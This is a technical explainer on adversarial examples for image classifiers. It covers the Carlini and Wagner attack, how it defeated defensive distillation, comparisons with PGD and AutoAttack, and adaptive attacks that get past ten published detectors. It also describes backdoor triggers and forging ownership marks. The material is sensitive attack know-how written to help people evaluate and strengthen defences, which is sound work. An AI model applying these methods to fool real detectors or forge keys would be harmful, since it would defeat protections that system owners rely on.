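# Testing defences built on adversarial examples with strong attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's

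## Adversarial examples and how defenders use them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or chosen output. Researchers had demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later introduced the name and drew attention to adversarial examples for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so faintly that people could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

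Adversarial examples were at first only a problem for anyone who ran a neural network. But because they can make one particular network respond in a known, odd way, defenders have since used them as training data, bait, access keys and evidence of theft. Each of these schemes depends on a claim about what an attacker cannot do. Researchers usually check the claim by running a strong attack, very often the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It uses gradient descent to search for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen label.

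Suppose a classifier $f$ assigns the label $f(x)$ to an input $x$. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

That is the untargeted version, in which any other label will do. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a label $t$ different from $f(x)$ and must make $f(x') = t$. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole change as one number, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Carlini and Wagner compare the new label with the correct one rather than with the model's earlier answer. This matters only for inputs the model already misclassifies. Under their definition, an untargeted attack on a classifier that is 80 percent accurate succeeds on a fifth of the inputs without changing them.

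Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round, with no budget. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic neural network, so every practical attack is an approximation. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a smaller change than the one it finds may also work. The bound from a weak attack is of little use because it may be far too high.

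### Measuring a small change

Most of the literature uses one of three norms. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Take a grey image of three by three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and alter it in two ways:

| Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
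|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the centre pixel by 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brighten all nine pixels by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 may add the faint haze but may not brighten the centre pixel that much, while one with an $L_0$ budget of one pixel may brighten the pixel but may not add the haze. The $L_2$ length of the haze also depends on the size of the image. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, have 784 pixels, so the same haze of 0.1 has an $L_2$ length of 2.8, nearly three times the length of turning one pixel from black to white. Readers therefore need to know the norm, the pixel scale and the dataset to interpret a budget of 0.3.

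None of these norms measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this but still use them, partly because the defence they were attacking had been claimed to be secure under two of them.

### Scores, confidences and gradients

A classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_k$ for $k$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into numbers that look like probabilities:

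$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the largest output becomes the label, and that output is the model's confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 20, 10 and 0 give 0.99995 and two numbers close to zero. In the second case the logits can change a lot while the confidences barely change, which is a good reason for an attacker to work with the logits directly, as the C&W attack does.

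To find a damaging change, the attacker borrows the calculus of training. An engineer who trains a network computes how the error would move if each weight moved a little, and adjusts the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the error would move if each *pixel* moved a little. This is the gradient with respect to the input, and it costs one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

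$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the training error on the correct label $y$. Nearly every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, the most the $L_\infty$ limit allows, in whichever direction raises the error. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

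On their account, such a crude step works because many small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and weights of average size 0.05, changing each pixel by only 0.1 shifts the score by almost 4. Random noise doesn't build up this way because its effects cancel on average. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51 percent of MNIST digits correctly after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable to people. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

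Networks can also misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient. This depends on the threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do. White-box attackers know the model's weights, while black-box attackers can only query the model and see either its confidence scores or just the predicted label.

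The definition of "white-box" varies. NIST uses it for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for anything between that and query access alone. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) test their defence under what they call a basic white-box model, where the attacker has the weights but not the training data or the detector that screens incoming inputs. NIST would class this as a gray-box attack. Either usage is defensible, but readers need to know what the attackers lacked to interpret a claim that a defence withstood white-box attacks.

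Black-box attackers can send the target many queries to estimate its gradient or follow the boundary between two labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Attackers can also rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. They train a substitute model, attack it with full white-box access, and send the resulting examples to the real target.

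Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others, an effect called transfer that appeared in the first experiments. Szegedy and colleagues trained six small classifiers on MNIST and tested each on the adversarial examples made for the others. Error rates ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair, and also depended on the direction of transfer. Examples from the larger of two similar networks produced 20.3 percent errors on the smaller, against 6.6 percent the other way. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on commercial classification services from Amazon and Google that reached misclassification rates of 96.19 and 88.94 percent after only 800 queries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range from a few percent to almost 100, depending on the two models and the data, so the rate for any particular pair is hard to predict.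 It also notes that attackers can raise the rate by making each example against several models at once.

### Backdoor triggers

Unlike the weaknesses that ordinary adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is a weakness that someone adds to a network on purpose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how a malicious trainer can do this. The trainer stamps a small pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images, gives those images a label of the trainer's choosing, and trains the network on the stamped and clean images together. The network then behaves normally on clean images, so a customer who checks its accuracy notices nothing, but it gives the chosen label to any image that carries the trigger. In one experiment the trigger was a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than one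 percent.

A backdoor trigger works on almost any input, while an ordinary adversarial change is usually designed for a single input. Planting a backdoor requires control over the model's training, not just its input. That control is hard for an outside attacker to get, but a defender who trains the model already has it.

### Four uses for a defender

Defenders first used adversarial examples as training data. In adversarial training, the defender generates adversarial examples against the model throughout training and adds them to the training set with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. To defeat the defence, an attacker must find another input within the perturbation budget that the retrained model still misclassifies.

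Adversarial examples can also reveal an attack. Some detectors look for traces that attacks unintentionally leave inside the network. Shan and colleagues plant their own backdoors, which they call trapdoors, to draw an attacker's search towards inputs that a detector can recognise. To succeed against these defences, an attacker must cause a wrong label without leaving a trace that the detector recognises.

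In access-key schemes, the defender makes the adversarial example. *ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives each authorised user an image that the protected model assigns to a specified class with unusually low confidence, such as 0.30. Anyone who cannot present such an image gets random answers. An attacker who has not received a key from the owner must forge one by producing an input that the model accepts.

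The last use is the ownership mark, a set of inputs and expected outputs offered as evidence that one model was copied from another. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) describes several schemes that use adversarial examples or backdoored images as the inputs. The owner sends these to the suspect model and claims ownership if enough of the answers match. Such a scheme has to withstand both a thief who alters the stolen model until the answers no longer match and a false accuser who forges a mark to fit somebody else's model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu and Zhang say that most schemes guard mainly against the thief. They show that a false accuser can succeed with transferable adversarial examples, because an independent model may well give the expected outputs too.

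Defenders who train on adversarial examples want them to become scarce, while those who issue them as keys or marks need to make them at will without others being able to do the same. Yet Xue and colleagues generate their keys with a version of the C&W attack, for which Carlini and Wagner published their code. *BlackMarks* (2019), an ownership scheme built on adversarial examples, answers that the owner keeps the generation settings secret and that the space of possible images is too large for an attacker to hit on the same ones. That may well be right about a thief hunting for the owner's images, but a forger needs only some input that the verifier will accept, and how hard such an input is to find depends on the verifier's rule rather than on the number of possible images.

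People also add protective perturbations to personal photographs or artworks before posting them. Researchers test these perturbations mainly by retraining image generators on the protected pictures, as in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024).

### Three meanings of "signature"

Papers on these schemes use "signature" for three quite different things, so readers can easily attribute the strength of one to another.

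An activation signature is a pattern of internal activations that a detector uses to recognise an attack. Shan and colleagues record the pattern that a trapdoor produces at an intermediate layer and flag new inputs that produce a similar one. Because similarity is a matter of degree, an attacker who has the weights and knows the pattern can measure how closely an input matches it and use gradients to make the match weaker.

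In *BlackMarks*, the "signature" is a string of bits that marks who owns a model. The owner decodes it from a suspect model's answers to a secret set of images. Every bit must be correct, so a thief can defeat the ownership claim by flipping one.

A digital signature is a string computed from a message with a secret key, using cryptography rather than a neural network. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The check only passes or fails, so a forger can't tell whether one failed attempt was closer than another and has no gradient to follow. According to NIST, cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

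"Fingerprint" is similarly ambiguous. Xue and colleagues use it to mean a user's credential, while Liu and Zhang use it to mean evidence of where a model came from. Calling the first an "access key" and the second an "ownership mark" avoids the confusion.

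## How the Carlini and Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner restated the search for the smallest adversarial change so that ordinary gradient descent could find much smaller changes than most earlier attacks found.

### From a condition to a loss

The attack starts from the problem Szegedy and colleagues posed, which is to find the smallest change $\delta$ that gives the image $x$ a target label $t$ and leaves it a valid image. Squaring the $L_2$ distance simplifies its gradient and doesn't affect which change is smallest. Gradient descent can't use the condition on the label directly, because the label stays the same over small changes in pixel values and then jumps, so it gives no useful gradient.

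Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a loss $g$ (written $f$ in their paper) that shrinks gradually and reaches zero when the target label wins:

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The inner maximum picks out the target's strongest rival, so $g$ measures how far that rival is ahead. They then add this loss to the distance, with a weight $c$:

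$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m.$$

The distance term keeps the image close to the original while the loss moves it towards the target label. Researchers can change the loss to suit a different defence, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) does for detectors. Xue and colleagues use a version of the same search to make access keys.

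Earlier attacks had also combined a distance with a loss. The loss was commonly cross-entropy, the usual training error, which depends on the softmax confidences. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST, including two that differed only in whether they compared confidences or logits. With random targets and the final attack's pixel handling, the confidence version found an adversarial example for 44 percent of images and the logit version found one for every image. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its changes were about 25 percent larger on average than the logit version's.

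Carlini and Wagner trace the difference to the weight $c$. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate, while the model's confidence in the target barely changes at first and then rises sharply. For one of the weaker losses, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and a half at the adversarial example. Any $c$ large enough to start that search is far too large later, when it drives the image towards the target without keeping the distance small. With a loss based on logits, a single value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

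### Valid pixels and the choice of c

The remaining condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The attack meets it with a change of variable:

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. A $w_i$ of 0 gives mid-grey, 1 gives a brightness of 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. The attacker can now search over $w$ without limiting its values.

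Clipping the pixels after every step is simpler, but it can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. In practice, the choice between these methods mattered less than the choice of loss. With the logit loss, clipping after every step gave changes about as small as those from $\tanh$, while clipping inside the loss gave changes about 18 percent larger. The main advantage of $\tanh$ is that it works with any optimiser, including Adam, which reached solutions of the same quality as plain gradient descent in far fewer steps.

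If $c$ is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the target label, and if it is too large, the search reaches the label but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger changes. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that succeeds, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70 percent of cases, the resulting change was within 5 percent of the smallest they could get with any $c$, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent.

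The attack takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of Adam in each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Gradient descent can also get stuck in a poor solution, so they suggest starting from several random points near the original image.

Carlini and Wagner also had to deal with rounding, because stored images have only 256 brightness levels and the changes were sometimes so small that rounding to the nearest level could undo them. When it did, a search that adjusted one pixel at a time always made the image fool the network again. Their success rates count only images that still fool the network after rounding.

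### Asking for a margin

With the loss as written, the search stops as soon as the target draws level with its strongest rival. To get a clearer misclassification, the attacker replaces the zero with $-\kappa$. The full $L_2$ attack is then

$$\text{minimise over } w:\quad \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot g\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big),$$

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

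The loss keeps falling until the target class's logit exceeds the largest other logit by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 when they want the smallest change to the input. A larger value requires a larger change, but the resulting examples are more likely to transfer to another model.

### A worked example

In a small example, a linear model with two classes receives an image of two pixels, both at 0.9. The true class's score leads the target's by 2, and the gradient of that lead is $(3,4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Moving directly against the gradient reduces the lead fastest, by 5 per unit of distance. The smallest $L_2$ change that removes the lead is therefore $2/5=0.4$. It lowers the pixels by 0.24 and 0.32, to 0.66 and 0.58.

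The attack reaches the same answer through $c$. After moving a distance $s$ in that direction, the attacker pays

$$s^2 + c\,\max(2-5s,\,0).$$

While the true class still leads, the slope of this expression is $2s-5c$, so the minimum is at $s=2.5c$. With $c=0.1$, the minimum is at $s=0.25$, where the true class leads by 0.75, and the attack fails. With $c=0.16$, the minimum reaches the boundary at $s=0.4$. A binary search for $c$ starting at 0.5 would next try 0.25 (success), 0.125 (failure) and 0.1875 (success), converging on 0.16.

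Any larger $c$ also gives 0.4 here, because the loss is flat beyond the boundary and only the distance term affects the result there. In practice, a $c$ that is too large gives worse results, because real networks are not linear and gradient descent takes steps of finite size.

With $\kappa=3$, the target has to lead by 3, so the search must remove 5 units of lead and the distance becomes 1.0. Since $s=2.5c$ still holds up to that distance, $c$ must be at least 0.4. The pixels end at 0.3 and 0.1, and the change is 2.5 times as large as before.

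### The other two norms

$L_0$, the number of altered pixels, has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner run the $L_2$ attack repeatedly. After each success they find the pixel that contributed least, freeze it at its original value and run the attack again on the rest, until the attack fails. In the example, the first pixel accounts for $3\times0.24=0.72$ of the lost lead and the second for 1.28. The attack freezes the first pixel and finds that lowering the second by 0.5 is enough. It can't freeze the second as well, so it ends up altering only one pixel.

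$L_\infty$ has a gradient, but it depends only on the pixel with the largest change. When gradient descent reduces that change, a different pixel becomes the largest, and the search goes back and forth between them. The attack instead penalises every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It lowers $\tau$ by 10% each time all the changes are below it, and stops when they no longer are.

Carlini and Wagner tested all three versions on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Every attack succeeded on every image. With random targets on MNIST, the $L_0$ attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two versions of an earlier attack. On CIFAR-10, the smallest untargeted $L_2$ changes averaged 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack.

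The $L_\infty$ attack had a much smaller advantage. Its average change with random targets on CIFAR-10 was 0.013, against 0.014 for a simple older method that repeats the fast gradient sign step. When each attack could pick the easiest wrong label, the older method did better, with an average change of 0.0078 against 0.0092. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones.

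### How the attack defeated defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack with one defence in mind. Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation, which adapts a method for passing knowledge from a large network to a small one. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

A higher temperature $T$ spreads the confidences more evenly. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records its confidences on the training images. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80 percent for seven and 20 percent for one. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those confidences at the same temperature, and deploys it with $T$ set back to 1.

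Papernot and colleagues reported early results in which distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Higher temperatures seemed to give more protection. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91 percent of the time at $T=1$, 24 percent at $T=5$ and 0.5 percent at $T=100$.

Carlini and Wagner explained these figures by the size of the logits. A network trained at $T=100$ has its logits divided by 100 during training, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. After training, the logits are no longer divided. Their summed size averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At that size, the leading confidence is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the others to exactly zero. The gradient of the confidences also rounds to zero, so an attack that depends on it cannot start.

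Multiplying a model's logits by a positive constant does not move the boundary between the classes. If the logits of the two-pixel model are multiplied by 100, the lead becomes 200 and its gradient $(300,400)$, of length 500, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is still 0.4. The C&W attack uses the lead, whose gradient is still usable, and the binary search settles on a smaller weight, 0.0016 instead of 0.16. However, a margin of $\kappa = 3$ now has almost no effect, because it requires a distance of only 0.406, where it used to require 1.0. Anyone comparing two models at the same $\kappa$ therefore needs to know how large their logits are.

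The first break came in July 2016. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits before the softmax, made two other small changes to a standard attack and got the label they wanted for 96.4 percent of MNIST images. On average they changed 4.7 percent of the pixels. A month later they released the full attack, which succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all three norms. With random targets, the average changes were:

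| Norm | MNIST | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances to an adversarial example rose by about 80 percent, though they were very small to begin with. An $L_2$ change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by about 1 percent of the full range. On MNIST, they found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between the distillation temperature and the distance to an adversarial example.

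Vanishing gradients do not explain every earlier failure. Papernot and colleagues had an attack that used logits, but they changed it to use confidences when they tested their defence. Carlini and Wagner say the logit version would have failed too, because it weights changes in every logit equally, including those of classes too unlikely to matter. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

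Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an unprotected network and testing them on the distilled one. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, the transfer rate rose steadily with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ and came close to 100 percent at about 20. Reaching a similar rate against a distilled network took a $\kappa$ of 40. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence test the defended model directly with a strong attack and also show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model do not transfer to it.

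The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that distillation can count as gradient masking, a term for defences that make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. According to the survey, Papernot and colleagues later published an extended version of distillation that addressed the original's numerical instabilities.

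### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The C&W attack asks how small a change can be and still work. Most of the other standard attacks fix a perturbation budget and ask whether any change within it works. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_k,y))\big).$$

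After each step, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back within the budget and the valid pixel range. Repeating the step matters because the gradient changes as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner found that on ImageNet, with random targets, FGSM succeeded on 2 percent of images and its repeated version on 99 percent.

PGD still needs someone to choose the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove such choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy as its loss and the other using a ratio of logit differences. The ratio stays the same when a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, so the scaling that protected distilled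 networks does not affect it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change, as C&W does, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses queries instead of gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates tended to succeed on different images. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022.

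| Attack | Looks for | Cost per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | An error within a budget | One gradient | Success or failure at that budget |
| PGD | An error within a budget | One gradient per step | Success or failure at that budget |
| AutoAttack | An error within a budget, by four methods | Thousands of passes through the model | Success or failure at that budget |
| C&W | The smallest change that gives a label | Up to 200,000 steps in the original tests | A distance |

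In the two-pixel example, lowering both pixels by $\varepsilon$ removes $7\varepsilon$ of the lead, so the smallest $L_\infty$ change that works is $2/7$, or about 0.286. FGSM and PGD both fail at a budget of 0.25 because no adversarial example exists within it. Both succeed at 0.3, but neither shows how close that budget is to the smallest change that works. The $L_2$ version of C&W lowers one pixel by 0.32, so anyone who checked its result against an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 would record a failure and wrongly credit the model with robustness.

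Fixed-budget attacks measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead measures a distance for each image, and counting the images whose distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ gives the robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$. The choice of budget can change which defence looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the $L_2$ budget that AutoAttack used on 20 defended CIFAR-10 models, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking.

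### How strong the attack is today

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks. They allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored how close it came to the best result from any of them. For each attack they plotted a model's robust accuracy against the budget and measured the area $A$ under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. $A^*$ is the same area when every image gets the smallest change that any attack found. The score is

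$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best combined result brings accuracy to zero. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100 percent.

No version of C&W made the top five under any norm. On CIFAR-10 with $L_2$, the leaders were DDN and a self-adjusting version of PGD, both at 92.9 percent. The best C&W implementation averages about 82 percent over the same five models. Those averages hide large differences between models and between software libraries:

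| CIFAR-10 model | Best $L_2$ attack | Best C&W version | Worst C&W version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.9 | 96.0 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0 | 95.2 | 44.8 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 95.8 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training with extra augmentation | 98.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 |

A good implementation of C&W comes within three points of the best attack on the undefended model and on both adversarially trained models, but it falls well behind on the other two models. One of those two hides its gradients. C&W became famous for defeating that kind of defence, though this model uses a different mechanism from distillation.

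The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the model with obfuscated gradients, the version of C&W in ART, a widely available toolbox, fooled the network on only 36.9 percent of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, so this figure points to a fault in the test and is not evidence that the defence works. Other attacks have the same problem: *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in ART.

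The 2,000-pass limit also puts C&W at a disadvantage. Most implementations run for 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for several values of $c$, so Cinà and colleagues had to reduce both the number of steps and the number of values to stay within the limit. DDN doesn't need to search for a value of $c$. It adjusts the length of the change separately from its direction, shortening the change after a step if the current image fools the model and lengthening it if not. Running C&W for longer might well close part of the gap, but the newer attacks do better with a small fraction of the computation C&W originally used.

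That explanation does not apply to the $L_\infty$ version. It averaged 62.5 percent on CIFAR-10, among the five worst results for that norm, and one implementation scored 0.6 percent on an adversarially trained model. Single-step FGSM averaged 62.9 percent. The $L_\infty$ version was already the weakest of the three in 2016, and surviving it is very little evidence that a defence is robust.

Researchers still use C&W in new work. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) runs it alongside AutoAttack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful than FGSM but needing more computation. Specialists in evaluation now largely use other attacks. Scionis and colleagues built their test from seven attacks that search for the smallest change, and C&W is not among them. Their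 $L_2$ combination used 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566, and it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences that they had not used to choose it. The margins were mostly a few points or less, and the comparison may favour their combination because they measured both against the best results of their own pool.

A successful C&W attack is as damaging to a defence now as it was in 2016, because any working adversarial example proves that the defence can fail, whatever method produced it. Withstanding the attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it was then, because methods that need less computation now often find smaller changes to the input, and a poor implementation of C&W can miss changes that the original would have found.

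## Attacks adapted to a particular defence

The published C&W attack searches for an image that is close to the original and gets the target label. If a defender adds a detector, a secret key or a random step, the search does not change, because its loss does not include the addition. Catching the resulting images therefore only shows that a detector works against attackers who ignore it. The default settings are also a problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so these attacks may work poorly or fail on a new one.

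An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know. This is roughly the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). If the defender later changes the defence, the attacker starts again with knowledge of the new version.

### Building an adaptive attack

The attacker starts from the defender's stated threat model, which fixes the norm, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, and then lists every condition the input must meet. Suppose a classifier with $N$ classes has a separate detector $D$, which gives a positive score to any image it classifies as an attack. A white-box attacker then needs a small change to the image that makes the classifier output the target label and keeps the detector's score negative.

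The C&W loss already covers the change and the label. To cover the detector, Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, treat "adversarial" as one more class:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & i \le N\\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & i = N+1.\end{cases}$$

If the largest logit is 8, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class the highest score, 12, while a detector score of −0.25 gives it only 6, which is below the largest logit. This works as long as the largest logit is positive. The attacker runs C&W on $G$ instead of $Z$, and any image that reaches the target label also gets past the detector. Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others, so a single weight $c$ can work throughout the search.

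Sometimes it is easier to meet the conditions in turn. One detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and rejects the image if the estimated density $\mathrm{KDE}(x')$ is too low. The attack adds the penalty

$$\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \eta,\; 0\big),$$

with $\eta$ set so that the penalty disappears once the image looks more typical than half the training set. Carlini and Wagner first ran the ordinary attack, then used its result as the starting point for a search that included the penalty. Each stage could have its own $c$.

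An adaptive attack can also fail because of a poor loss, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Another detector runs the network 30 times with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and rejects images whose outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the extra-class method, it still caught 60 percent of their images. The detector measures variation in the confidences, not the logits, so again no value of $c$ suited the whole search. They then sampled several fixed versions of the random network and added up the ordinary C&W losses on all of them. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

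### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, including those two, at three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has its weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. All the attacks were targeted and used $L_2$, and the distances below are averages.

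| Detector | Ordinary C&W attack | Adaptive white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; MNIST distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | 98% caught on MNIST | Always succeeds; MNIST distance 2.31 |
| Second network that reads inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; CIFAR-10 distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
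| Principal components of the image | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving the later components alone |
| Classifier limited to the leading components | Not reported | Less robust on MNIST than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught on MNIST at the first stage, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Not caught on either dataset | Not needed |
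| Density of hidden activations | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; MNIST distance 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed; distance 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | 80% of low-confidence examples stop working on MNIST | Succeeds with no increase in distance |

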